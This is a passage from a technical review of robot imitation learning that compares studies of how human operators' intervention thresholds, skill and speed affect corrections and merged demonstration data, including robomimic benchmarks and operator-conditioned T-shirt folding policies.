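The participants' explanations fit the idea that they had different thresholds for intervening. Novices acted on visible signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot hit a wall because it sometimes freed itself. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each intervention. The robot explored significantly more of the tunnels with help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, but novices' help made no significant difference. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experts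 (6.8) and higher than intermediates (4.2). Only 19 participants answered that question, but the result is a reason not to use self-rated confidence to decide whose data to trust.

Placing a waypoint for a slow robot differs from taking over an arm, where half a second can matter. The operator study by Ai and colleagues is much smaller but uses live corrections. Three members of their lab, two with experience controlling robots remotely and one without, supervised a real arm hanging mugs on a rack. After about 25 practice episodes each, all three started with the same policy. They were all told to take over when failure seemed likely and to hand back control once the robot could continue.

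In the first round, three operators given the same instructions were in control for 34.6%, 16.1% and 16.4% of the recorded time. If the recordings were equally long and a laboratory merged them, the first operator would supply about 52% of the correction samples. The cause of the difference can't be determined from the share of time in control, because that share rises when an operator takes over earlier, corrects more slowly or waits longer to hand back control.

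### What prompts a takeover

A threshold model has to specify what the operator reacts to. *Q-OIL* examined this in 24 training runs, one per participant on each of three tasks, totaling about 200,000 time steps. The eight participants watched the robot arm through two camera views as it learned by reinforcement learning, and took over with a 3D mouse.

The researchers needed a measure of how well the robot was doing that did not depend on the participants' opinions. For each task, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate reference policy and a value function V*(s), which estimates the future reward from state s. The robot earns a reward only when it succeeds, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by a discount factor γ. A state d steps from success is therefore worth about γ^d, so its value can be used to estimate how many steps remain. With γ = 0.99, a value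 of 0.80 means about 22 steps remain, and a value of 0.64 means about 44.

The researchers first tested whether single bad actions triggered takeovers. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best action in the same state was nearly the same whether or not the participant intervened. They then measured progress over the preceding k steps as V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}). Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall in value, and progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and task.

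This led to a simple model, in which the probability of a takeover is

α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The best fit used a window of nine steps and a threshold δ of −0.158, with α = 0.60 and β = 0.38. Because δ is negative, the value has to fall before the higher probability applies. A fall from 0.80 to 0.64, for example, means that the robot is about 22 steps further from success after nine steps of motion. The paper says people intervene when progress stalls, but under its fitted rule the higher probability applies only when the robot gets further from success.

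The researchers compared the model with two alternatives on human data not used to fit it. One alternative predicts a takeover when the robot's current action is poor, as in Luo and colleagues' rule. The other predicts takeovers at random, as often as the participants took over. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

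| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Recent progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not occur. The researchers asked participants to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so the result may partly reflect the study's protocol. They also fitted one set of parameters to all participants to capture general behaviour. Fitting δ separately for each participant would have measured each operator's threshold, which anyone merging their data would want to know.

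Another test compared simulated supervisors with human ones. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking. With those that reacted to the current action, HG-DAgger ranked higher than it did with people. All the simulated supervisors corrected the robot with similarly imperfect policies, so the rankings differed because of when they intervened. The match suggests that the progress model is useful for comparing algorithms, but it covers only six methods and does not show that the simulated takeovers came at the right moments.

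Lack of progress also cannot explain why an operator responds late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observed several kinds of delay when a human expert supervised agents in simulation. Sometimes the expert did not react in time. At other times the expert saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Inattention and patience look the same in a log, so after each intervention Zhu and colleagues asked the expert how much error they had been tolerating.

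Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that policies generally learn less from delayed corrections than from prompt ones, because late corrections teach them less about avoiding trouble. Their remedy accounts for the expert's intervention threshold when comparing stretches of behaviour. It ranks a stretch that provoked a takeover below an uninterrupted one only if the expert was at least as tolerant during the interrupted stretch. The same logic could apply to two people, though Zhu and colleagues did not test it with several operators. If a permissive operator interrupts one approach and a cautious operator allows another, the first approach is probably worse. The reverse case is inconclusive, because the cautious operator may simply have acted sooner.

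### How good the corrections are

The reference value function in *Q-OIL* can also compare the human's action with the action the robot would have taken in the same state. By this measure, the human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, the range quoted earlier.

A further measure divides the number of steps to success after a given action by the number after the best action:

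suboptimality = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

The average score was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for full demonstrations, where 1 is optimal. If the best action leaves the robot 20 steps from success, an action that scores 3.16 leaves it about 63 steps away. The researchers also scored whole corrections by how many steps closer to success they brought the robot per step of human control. On this measure, a score of 1 matches the reference policy's pace. The researchers found that 83.0% of corrections scored below 1 and 30.1% scored below 0, meaning that the robot ended further from success than it began.

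Part of the gap between corrections and demonstrations may come from how far from the goal they start. A delay of 10 steps gives a ratio of 1.1 when the best route takes 100 steps, but a ratio of 2 when it takes 10. Corrections that cluster close to the goal would therefore score worse than demonstrations of the whole task, even with the same hesitation. The reference policy may also undervalue methods that are as good as the one it learned for each task. The interface also limited participants' control, since they could move the gripper but not rotate it.

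These findings don't make it safe to assume that every correction is right. The study is less informative about how much skill varies from person to person, which is the harder question for merging data. The robot learned from each participant's own corrections, so participants soon supervised different policies. A participant whose robot improved quickly would have faced better robot actions, which are harder to beat, and could have scored lower for that reason alone.

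### How intervention changes as the policy improves

Ai and colleagues followed their three operators through three rounds of correction and retraining, with 25 episodes per round. The share of time spent in control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. These are running totals, so the final figures include the first round. If the rounds were about equally long, the operators were in control for roughly 10%, 13% and 14% of the time in the last two rounds, which puts the second operator close to the others after intervening about twice as much in the first round.

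That convergence has more than one explanation. Each operator's corrections were used to train a separate policy, so by the second round the three operators were supervising different policies. The most active operator may have trained a policy that needed less help, or may have come to trust the robot more. The researchers also excluded failed attempts from the data, which removes the episodes in which an operator waited too long to rescue the robot. Such episodes may be the main drawback of a permissive style. Since the study tracks only how much people intervened, it cannot show whose corrections produced the best policy.

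In the main experiments, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4% over the four rounds and time under human control fell by 72.0%, so the average takeover also became shorter. The remaining corrections concentrated on the hardest parts of each task. When the robot packed books into a basket, for example, operators soon needed to help less with picking up the books but kept intervening when it had to lift the basket with both hands. Corrections from different rounds therefore cover different problems. If one operator works in the early rounds and another in the later ones, their data will differ even if they have the same threshold and skill.

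An older experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues also measured success. Three operators used smartphones to correct a simulated arm that had to pick up a coffee pod, insert it into a machine and close the lid. Each operator recorded 30 demonstrations, trained a base policy on them and gave three rounds of corrections for each learning method. Average success rose from 52.0% for the base policies to 69.6% with HG-DAgger and 87.5% with a method that sampled human and robot steps equally. Doubling the amount of full demonstrations raised success to 64.9%.

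Each operator had a separate dataset and policy throughout. The experiment therefore shows that equal sampling works for several people individually, but it doesn't test whether their corrections work well together. Each round ended when the operator had supplied new human-controlled samples amounting to about a third of the original demonstrations, so someone who rarely intervened had to supervise more episodes to reach the quota. This removed one of the usual differences between cautious and permissive operators, the amount of correction data they supply. In a merged dataset, such a quota would give operators equal total weight, though not equal weight in each situation. Mandlekar and colleagues expected their method to suit crowdsourced data from many operators, but left that test to future work.

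### Experiments that merge corrections

Studies with many operators usually don't train policies on the data they collect. In the user study for *BlenDAgger* (2026), a system that blends human and robot control, 14 non-experts each corrected the robot in 20 trials. They used two intervention methods and supervised two policies, one of which had already been fine-tuned once. The researchers used expert data for that fine-tuning, partly because the two-hour sessions were too short to fine-tune a policy and partly so that every participant would supervise the same policies. This made the participants comparable, but the study doesn't show what a policy would learn from all of their corrections.

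*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots. Its method starts from a shared policy trained on human demonstrations and then on pooled takeovers from several robots, but its experiments cover the next stage, in which the robots learn from their own successes.

In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) merged corrections from three users that were computer programs, under controlled conditions. In one simulated task, a robot carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall. User A prefers the low gap, users B and C prefer the high one, and they also disagree about where to put the object or how fast to move. The users take turns supervising sessions of 10 episodes. After each session, the policy trains on batches that are half new corrections, a quarter earlier corrections from all users and a quarter original demonstrations.

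They mainly studied how to remove one user's influence, so they did not test whether the merged policy did better than separate ones. They could, however, rerun the whole history without a given user to see how the robot would have turned out. When they instead deleted that user's corrections and retrained on everyone else's in one randomly mixed pass, the robot's behaviour was different, shifting towards the preferences of whichever user came first in each round. With the order A, B, C, the share of test episodes in which the robot followed A's preferences was 25 percentage points higher than it should have been. With the order reversed, the share for C was 19 points too high.

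The researchers traced this to the loss of training order. When a policy trains session by session, the latest corrections influence it most, and mixing all the sessions removes that advantage. The weighted average derived earlier assumes that the policy fits the whole dataset at once. In a laboratory that updates its policy after every shift, the result also depends on which operator worked last.

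One user's teaching can also alter the corrections that others give. When the simulated users took over completely, this effect was small: the others intervened in somewhat different places and for different reasons, but no more often. It became more important when users only nudged the robot. The log then records

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_expert

where α is the strength of the correction. At α = 0.3, the recorded action is 70% the robot's own, including whatever the robot has learned from previous users. None of the methods that Pathak and Krishna tried could fully remove a user's influence from nudges of this strength, because traces of it remained in everyone else's corrections. In systems with shared control, labelling each correction with the operator's name therefore does not fully separate one person's data from another's.

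Later corrections alone also failed to erase an unwanted habit. Pathak and Krishna removed one user and continued training with the others, who all opposed that user's preferred gap. The habit shrank to 15% of its original strength and then stayed there, because the departed user's corrections were still in the shared store of past data. Deleting those corrections reduced the habit to 2%.

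## Benchmark experiments on demonstrations from several operators

Researchers have seldom trained robots on several people's merged corrections, but they have often merged demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released robomimic, a standard collection of demonstration datasets, with a comparison of learning methods in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six operators used smartphones to control simulated robot arms, and some of the operators were thousands of miles away. The researchers labelled two experienced operators "better", two adequate ones "okay" and two inexperienced ones "worse". On most tasks, each of the six recorded 50 successful demonstrations, for a total of 300 per task. One experienced operator recorded 200 for comparison.

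Two especially informative tasks are Can, in which the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one, and Square, in which it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod. Square takes more precision. The operators worked at different speeds. Square demonstrations averaged 7.6 seconds for the single experienced operator, 9.3 for the better pair, 13.3 for the okay pair and 17.9 for the worse pair.

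### Adding worse demonstrations to better ones

The central comparison is between two policies. Plain behaviour cloning (BC) chooses each action from the current observation alone. BC-RNN also uses a summary of recent observations, which a recurrent neural network carries from one step to the next. The system clears this summary every ten steps (half a second). Both policies received the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The table gives their success rates.

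| Training data | Demonstrations | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% | 56.7% | 92.0% |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Better and worse pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 100% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.0% | 100% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 95.3% | 100% |

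On Square, adding 100 worse demonstrations to 100 better ones lowered the success rate of plain behaviour cloning by 12 percentage points but raised that of BC-RNN by about 7. On Can, the same addition also hurt plain behaviour cloning, while BC-RNN had almost no room to improve. Each figure is the average of only three training runs, and BC-RNN's runs on the mixed Square data varied by about six points, so its gain is less certain than plain behaviour cloning's drop.

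Policies trained on the 300 mixed demonstrations never outperformed those trained on the 200 from one person. On Square, BC-RNN scored 6 points lower with the mixed data and plain behaviour cloning scored 26 points lower, even though policies trained on mixed data had 25 seconds to finish and the others had 20.

BC-RNN's gain also depended on receiving exact object positions as input. When Mandlekar and colleagues gave it camera images instead, adding the worse demonstrations lowered its success rate slightly, from 60.0% to 57.3% on Square and from 96.0% to 92.7% on Can. Robots outside a simulator usually have to work from images, so the result with exact positions does not establish that a policy with memory can safely be trained on weaker data.

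### Why memory and several peaks help

A person's next move depends partly on what they were just doing, and half a second of history can show how fast and in which direction the arm has been moving. The policy can then continue in the same manner instead of switching between operators' styles. The results fit this explanation, since memory added 25 points on the Square data from six operators but only 5 on the data from a single operator.

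When the researchers added the gripper's velocity to the observations, BC-RNN's success on the mixed Square data fell from 78.0% to 16.0%, so knowing the arm's speed does not by itself explain the recurrent network's benefit. They suspect that the network overfitted to information it did not need. They did not test which aspect of the recurrent network produced the gain.

Both policies could represent several alternative actions. Instead of one action, they output a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution made of five bell curves:

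p(a | s) = Σ_k w_k(s) · N(a; μ_k(s), σ_k(s)²)

Each curve k has its own centre μ_k, width σ_k and weight w_k, so the network can put one peak on each side of an obstacle and little probability in between. In testing, the policy picks curve k with probability w_k and takes an action very close to its centre.

Replacing the mixture with a single predicted action lowered BC-RNN from 78.0% to 58.0% on the six operators' Square data, but only from 84.0% to 82.0% on the single operator's. On Transport, a task in which two arms hand over a hammer, it fell from 65.3% to 27.3% with mixed data and from 71.3% to 69.3% with data from experienced operators. The mixture's several peaks mattered mainly when the data came from people of varied skill, although they made almost no difference on Transport with camera images. They were also not enough on their own. Plain behaviour cloning had the same five peaks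 and still got worse when the weaker demonstrations were added, and a policy without memory can switch peaks from one step to the next.

Newer policies often generate actions by gradually refining random noise, which also lets them represent several peaks in the distribution of actions. Across 28 behaviour-cloning benchmarks, *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage of such policies mostly to combining injected noise with computation in several supervised steps. A newer policy may therefore score better on mixed data without having separated the operators' styles.

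### Why offline reinforcement learning did badly

Offline reinforcement learning seems well suited to data of mixed quality. It learns from recorded data without further trials and trains a critic to estimate the future reward from an action. If the critic is accurate, the policy can favour the better operators' actions without labels identifying the operators.

Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) generates actions resembling those in the data and executes the one its critic rates highest. With all six operators' data, it succeeded in 14.0% of Square episodes, compared with 52.7% for plain behaviour cloning. Mandlekar and colleagues then gave BCQ the same action generator as plain behaviour cloning, so that the two differed only in how they chose among the generated actions. Choosing by the critic succeeded in only 4.0% of episodes, compared with 52.7% for choosing at random.

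One possible reason is that every demonstration succeeded and the reward came only at the end, so the critic had little except speed to distinguish good actions from bad. But including failures did not solve the problem in another dataset, where one operator recorded two episodes from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and tossing it out of reach in the other. BCQ reached 44.7% on this dataset, compared with 70.0% for BC-RNN.

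These results are no longer state of the art. *SERNF* (2026) uses critics that score chunks of actions instead of single actions. On the multi-operator datasets with camera images, its offline reinforcement learning raised the success rate from its own imitation policy's 79% to 91% on Lift, a simple cube-lifting task, and from 61% to 68% on Square. Both methods scored 96% on Can. The earlier failure therefore came at least partly from the algorithms of the time.

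### Comparing equal numbers of demonstrations

The 2021 comparison is seriously confounded because adding 100 worse demonstrations also doubles the size of the dataset. The single operator's data give a rough idea of the effect of size. Going from 100 to 200 of that person's demonstrations raised BC-RNN's score on Square from 67.3% to 84.0%, or about 17 points, while adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's raised it by 7. The worse demonstrations helped, but much less than the same number of good ones might have.

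The groups also differ in several ways at once. The worse operators are slower, fumble more grasps and may follow different strategies. With only two people in each group, a result can also reflect one person's habits. The researchers tested 40 saved versions of each policy during training and reported the best one. For BC-RNN on the single operator's Square data, the best version scored 84.0% and the last one 74.0%. The version that best predicted held-out demonstrations, which can be chosen without robot trials, scored only 7.3%. A laboratory with a real robot can rarely test 40 versions, so it should expect lower scores than those published.

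Researchers still use these datasets. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) treats the multi-operator sets as a harder test than data from proficient operators. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) mixes the best and worst demonstrations in equal parts, though it still reports the maximum success across saved versions. Other researchers have used the skill labels to test methods for filtering demonstrations or weighting operators.

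In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) removed two of these problems by holding the number of demonstrations fixed and scoring only the final version of each policy. They trained BC-RNN on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations from the better and worse pairs, varying the worse pair's share. Most combinations had 24 training runs. They tested every policy from the same 100 starting positions, let it run for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it succeeded. The table gives the results on Square with 100 demonstrations.

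| Training data | Success within 25 seconds | Success within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 better | 55% | 57% |
| 50 better and 50 worse | 38% | 47% |
| 100 worse | 35% | 52% |

On Square, the worse operators' data was at a disadvantage mostly because policies trained on it often completed the task after the 25-second limit used in 2021. Thirteen of these operators' own 100 demonstrations also ran past that limit. Guo and colleagues measured the gap as the number of worse demonstrations needed per better demonstration to achieve the same success. Across all the dataset sizes, this ratio was 1.55 with the 25-second limit and only 1.11 with 100 seconds. On Can it fell less, from 1.88 to 1.61, so the worse operators' data there had weaknesses that extra time did not fix.

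Lateness does not explain the middle row. With 100 seconds allowed, the half-and-half policies did worse than those trained on either group alone. Guo and colleagues measured this cost of mixing against a simple prediction. If a worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a better one whatever it is mixed with, the average demonstration in a half-and-half set is worth

½ + ½ · (1/1.55) ≈ 0.82

of a better one, and the mixed set has to be 1.22 times as large as an all-better set to do equally well. It actually had to be about 13% larger than that. The extra cost stayed at 13% to 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds.

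The worse operators' demonstrations are longer, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences in a set meant to be split evenly. Retraining with every demonstration equally likely to appear did not remove the penalty from pooling, which was 14%, compared with 15% under ordinary sampling in the same experiment.

Mixing demonstrations lowered success even when both operators were skilled. Policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one better operator had, on average, about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on 20 from each of the two better operators. The effect also depended on which operators were paired, in ways that skill labels alone would not have predicted. Combining either better operator with one of the worse operators required about 30% more demonstrations than predicted, whereas pairing one of them with the other worse operator required 15% fewer.

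Weaker demonstrations can still be worth keeping once a laboratory has them. In all four cases that Guo and colleagues tested, adding an equal number of worse demonstrations to a set of better ones increased success. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped as much as adding about 18 better ones. But paying for new demonstrations from worse operators can be a poor use of money. They took nearly twice as long per demonstration, so building a Square dataset from their work would be cheaper only if they earned less than a third as much per hour as the better operators.

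These are the most careful measurements on robomimic data, but they cover only four people and two simulated tasks, and the policies receive exact object positions. In a smaller experiment with a diffusion policy, a newer type that refines noise into actions, mixing operators' data also appeared to reduce performance, but the result was too uncertain to confirm this.

### Differences in path and in speed

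Two demonstrations of the same task can follow different paths, or follow the same path at different speeds. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that training should keep the differences in path, because they represent valid strategies, but remove the differences in speed. They used AgiBot World, a dataset of over a million demonstrations recorded on one model of two-armed robot, and GO-1, a policy that predicts chunks of actions.

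An operator's speed affects such a policy because each chunk covers a fixed number of time steps. Suppose two operators move a slice of bread along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. From the same starting image, the fast operator's chunk may end above the plate and the slow operator's only halfway there. The policy then gets two different training targets for the same image, although both operators are moving the bread to the same place.

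Shi and colleagues estimate a normal speed for each situation and adjust each chunk to match. Using one speed for every movement would remove the conflict, but also useful changes of pace, such as slowing down to insert a plug or pausing to pour. Stretching or compressing whole demonstrations to the same length does not work because an operator may be fast in one part of a task and slow in another.

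They first measure the movement in a chunk, v, by summing the absolute changes in the gripper's position and orientation after putting both on a common scale. They then train an action-rate model to predict v from the robot's camera images. Training minimises squared error, so the model learns the average movement in similar-looking situations. They freeze the part of the network that processes the images, which makes it harder for the model to memorise how fast each demonstration went.

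For each training example, the method then looks for the length L at which the recorded movement comes closest to the predicted amount:

L = argmin_L | predicted movement − v(next L actions) |

Finally, it stretches or compresses those L actions to fill the usual chunk of T steps. Suppose chunks have 30 steps and the model predicts 12 centimetres of movement. If a fast operator covers that distance in 20 steps and a slow one takes 40, the method converts both to 30 steps. Both chunks then cover 12 centimetres, and each still follows its operator's path. The method keeps L between half and one and a half times T to limit the damage from bad predictions. If an operator needs 60 steps, L stops at 45 and the chunk covers only 9 centimetres.

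The method deliberately averages the operators, but only in speed, which is usually safer than averaging their paths.

Shi and colleagues pre-trained GO-1 on a tenth of AgiBot World and fine-tuned it on four tasks with a real robot. Evaluators who did not know which policy they were watching scored each step of a task 0, 0.5 or 1, in 30 trials per task. The table gives the average scores.

| Stages with adjusted speeds | Pour water | Fold shorts | Make a sandwich | Wipe a table | Mean |
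|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Pre-training only | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Adjusting speeds in both stages raised the mean score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as pre-training on two and a half times as many demonstrations did. With the full dataset, the mean rose from 0.58 to 0.64. On the sandwich and table tasks, GO-1-Pro, the model fine-tuned on adjusted data, did better with 60 demonstrations than ordinary GO-1 did with 120. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring rules, which give only half marks for some steps if the robot takes too long. A change in speed can therefore affect the score directly, as it can with the time limit in robomimic.

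Shi and colleagues did not vary the number of operators or group the recordings by operator, although they present their results as evidence about "expert diversity". Their definition of diversity also includes each person's own inconsistency. An operator who works quickly in the morning and slowly in the afternoon would create the same conflict as two people with different habits. The experiment therefore supports removing differences in speed, whatever their source, but does not show how much of the problem comes from having many operators.

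Research on first-person video of people at work has a similar gap. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) notes that no controlled study of pre-training on such video has varied the number of people while holding the hours of video fixed. It also cites BC-Z, an earlier robot-learning project in which pooling data from several robots and operators made a single task harder to learn, but pooling across many tasks overcame the difficulty. Mixing operators may therefore reduce the performance of a general-purpose policy less than that of robomimic's single-task policies.

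The case for keeping differences in path is also incomplete, because Shi and colleagues did not test what happens without them. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which describes a portable system for controlling robots remotely, found that each participant brought the two arms together in a distinct area of the workspace during the same task, and treats this as valuable diversity. But preserving every path does not necessarily improve a policy. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) modifies a diffusion policy so that it uses all the demonstrated ways of doing a task more evenly. In simulated tasks with two alternatives, the success rate hardly changed. On a real robot, it fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in another. A laboratory might still want the alternatives, for example in case an obstacle blocks the usual route, but keeping them may make the policy less successful.

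### From demonstrations to corrections

These experiments all used demonstrations, which differ from corrections in ways that affect almost every number above. In robomimic, every operator starts the task from the same range of positions, so their demonstrations cover much the same situations. Corrections start wherever the policy has gone wrong and the operator has decided to act. A ratio such as 1.55 worse demonstrations to one better one therefore cannot be applied to corrections. If only permissive operators supply recoveries, a cautious operator's corrections to small drifts would not replace them, however many there were.

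Robomimic's multi-operator sets also contain only successful demonstrations. Corrections don't always succeed, and in *Q-OIL* almost a third left the robot further from success than before. Merging corrections could therefore do more harm than Guo and colleagues measured. It could also do less, because operators with different thresholds often supply data in different situations and so contradict each other less.

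A slow demonstration in robomimic usually came from a less skilled operator, but a slow correction may be what the robot needs to learn. In the earlier cup example, the cautious operator slowed the robot to 2 cm/s and the permissive one to 4 cm/s. An action-rate model trained on the whole log would treat the overall average of 6.5 cm/s as normal, so the method would speed up their corrections, within its limits, to 3 cm/s and 6 cm/s respectively. If the cup tips over above 5 cm/s, the permissive operator's safe corrections would become unsafe. A model trained only on corrections would instead predict about 2.2 cm/s, and the method would bring both operators close to that speed, which is harmless here.

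Short corrections are also a problem, because the method needs up to one and a half chunks of a slow movement to compress it. If chunks last a second and the operator realigns the gripper in half a second, the recording continues with the robot's own motion, and the adjusted chunk would mix that motion with the operator's correction.

Memory may also help less with correction data. During a demonstration, the half-second of history that BC-RNN uses contains the operator's own movement, which indicates how that person will continue. When a deployed policy starts to go wrong, that history contains the policy's own drift instead, which is rare in the training data if the policy trained only on corrections. Engineers could include the moments before each takeover as context without training the policy to imitate them, but none of these experiments tested this.

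The warning about sampling probably applies to corrections too. Guo and colleagues could not remove the harm from mixing operators' demonstrations by giving each demonstration equal weight, so giving each operator's corrections equal weight may not remove it either. Their design would also suit corrections. Several operators could supervise the same policy from the same starting positions, and researchers could then compare policies trained on equal numbers of corrections from one person and from several. However, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists recordings of failure and recovery among the kinds of robot data that remain scarce.

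## Trials of policies told which operator produced the data

A policy with memory can sometimes infer from recent motion which operator's style it is continuing. With operator conditioning, engineers instead give the policy the operator's identity as an extra input during training, and at deployment they choose which operator's behaviour the robot should reproduce.

### How the label works

In a policy that takes written instructions, the label can be part of the prompt, such as "fold the shirt, operator 7". Engineers leave the label out of a random share of the training examples so that the policy also learns to work without one. If the network fits the data well, prompting the trained policy without a label gives the same mixture of operators as ordinary merging. Naming an operator makes the policy imitate that person, which in the earlier speed example means 2 cm/s for the cautious operator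 and 4 cm/s for the permissive one.

A laboratory could also train a separate policy for each operator, but each policy would then learn from only a fraction of the data. A single policy conditioned on the operator's name uses everyone's recordings to learn what a sleeve looks like and how cloth moves, and uses the name only to account for differences between operators.

### Folding T-shirts in two people's styles

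In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a policy told which operator produced the data on a real two-armed robot. They trained it on full demonstrations from many operators, not on corrections. Their dataset, ABC-130K, holds about 3,550 hours of recordings with anonymous operator IDs, including about 269 hours of T-shirt folding. For this trial they kept only the later half of each operator's episodes, because people tend to fold better with practice.

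The researchers prompted the policy with the names of two operators. One had recorded the most episodes (1,183, or 19.5 hours) and took 59 seconds on average. The other had recorded 226 episodes, took 205 seconds on average and folded less well. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy on everyone's data without names and another on the faster operator's data alone.

Each condition had ten trials, five with a small blue shirt and five with a large yellow one, both new to the robot and randomly crumpled. Each trial lasted up to 390 seconds. The robot earned one point each for picking up and placing the shirt, flattening it, making one proper fold, completing the fold, and putting the shirt in the corner.

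| Training data | Operator named at deployment | Mean score (out of 5) | Completed | Mean time | Fold quality (high / medium / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without names | None | 3.8 | 4 of 10 | 302 s | 2 / 2 / 0 |
| Faster operator only | None | 3.3 | 2 of 10 | 369 s | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Everyone, with names | Faster operator | 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 237 s | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Everyone, with names | None | 4.4 | 6 of 10 | 247 s | 1 / 4 / 1 |
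| Everyone, with names | Slower operator | 4.0 | 5 of 10 | 277 s | 1 / 1 / 3 |

The last three rows come from a single trained policy, so only the prompt differs between them. As one would hope, naming the better operator gave the best results, and naming the weaker one gave the worst of the three.

### How much ten trials can show

In the main comparison, the policy told which operator produced the data completed 8 folds in 10 trials, and the policy from ordinary merging completed 4. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 17% of the time, by a two-sided Fisher's exact test. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty of a ten-trial success rate at about 30 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. If the true success rates were 80% and 40%,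 about 28 trials per policy would have given the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Comparing prompts within the same policy better isolates the effect of the name. The gap there is 8 against 5 (p = 0.35).

Allshire and colleagues also conclude that training with names is "strictly beneficial" even when nobody supplies a name at deployment, because the policy trained this way completed 6 folds, against 4 for ordinary merging. The p-value for this comparison is 0.66. In theory the two policies should behave alike, since both are trained to reproduce the same mixture. Names might still make training easier by explaining differences that the network would otherwise treat as noise, but ten trials are too few to show this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calculates that separating two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points takes 57 matched pairs of trials.

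Only one gap in the table is unlikely to be chance when taken by itself. The policy prompted with the faster operator's name scored 8, against 2 for the policy trained on that operator alone (p = 0.02). But this is one of ten possible comparisons, and the two policies differed in more than the label. The single-operator policy had only 19.5 hours of data, and the researchers stopped its training at 30,000 steps instead of 100,000 because it overfitted with longer training. The result suggests that other people's demonstrations are worth keeping, but it doesn't show that the names made them useful.

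The mean scores add little to the completion counts. Assuming every completed fold earned all five points, the unfinished trials averaged between 2.9 and 3.5 points in every condition, so the mean scores differ mainly because some conditions had more completed folds than others.

The policy plans each chunk of motion as a continuation of its most recent actions, and the number of those actions mattered as much as the operator's name. With the faster operator's name, the policy completed the 8 folds in the table when it continued from one action, but only 5 when it continued from four. It also completed 5 with the slower operator's name.

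### Why the robot redid its folds

When prompted with the faster operator's name, the robot often went back a step, for instance flattening a partly folded shirt again after a poor fold. With the slower operator's name, it moved on more readily and left worse folds. Allshire and colleagues think that the faster operator was stricter about when to go on to the next step, and that the policy learned this from the demonstrations.

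That would matter for corrections, because an operator's intervention threshold is also a standard for when things are good enough to continue. If a policy can learn one such standard from an operator's name, it might learn the intervention threshold the same way.

The times in the table are consistent with extra reworking. Trials that reached the limit count as 390 seconds, so a condition with more failures has a longer average. If all unfinished trials ran to the limit, completed folds took about 199 seconds when the policy was given the faster operator's name and 164 seconds when it was given the slower operator's. The policy may have reproduced the faster operator's quality, but it did not reproduce that operator's speed.

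However, the robot also re-flattened shirts by mistake. In a separate test, Allshire and colleagues started it with half-folded shirts and gave it no information about which step it had reached. It flattened them again in 5 of 10 trials, and in 4 of those it grabbed a shirt that it had already folded or put away. On camera, a finished fold can look much like a crumpled shirt. The problem disappeared when a second network supplied the current step to the policy, so some of the apparent perfectionism may have come from misidentifying the step. The scoring also favored repeated attempts, since evaluators counted only the best of several folds and the only penalty for trying again was the time it took.

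Anyone could check the explanation against the public data, which include an operator ID and step labels for every T-shirt episode. If the faster operator had a stricter standard, that person should have redone poor folds more often than others. An average of 59 seconds leaves little time to redo folds, though someone who folds well may rarely need to.

### Labelling how well the task went

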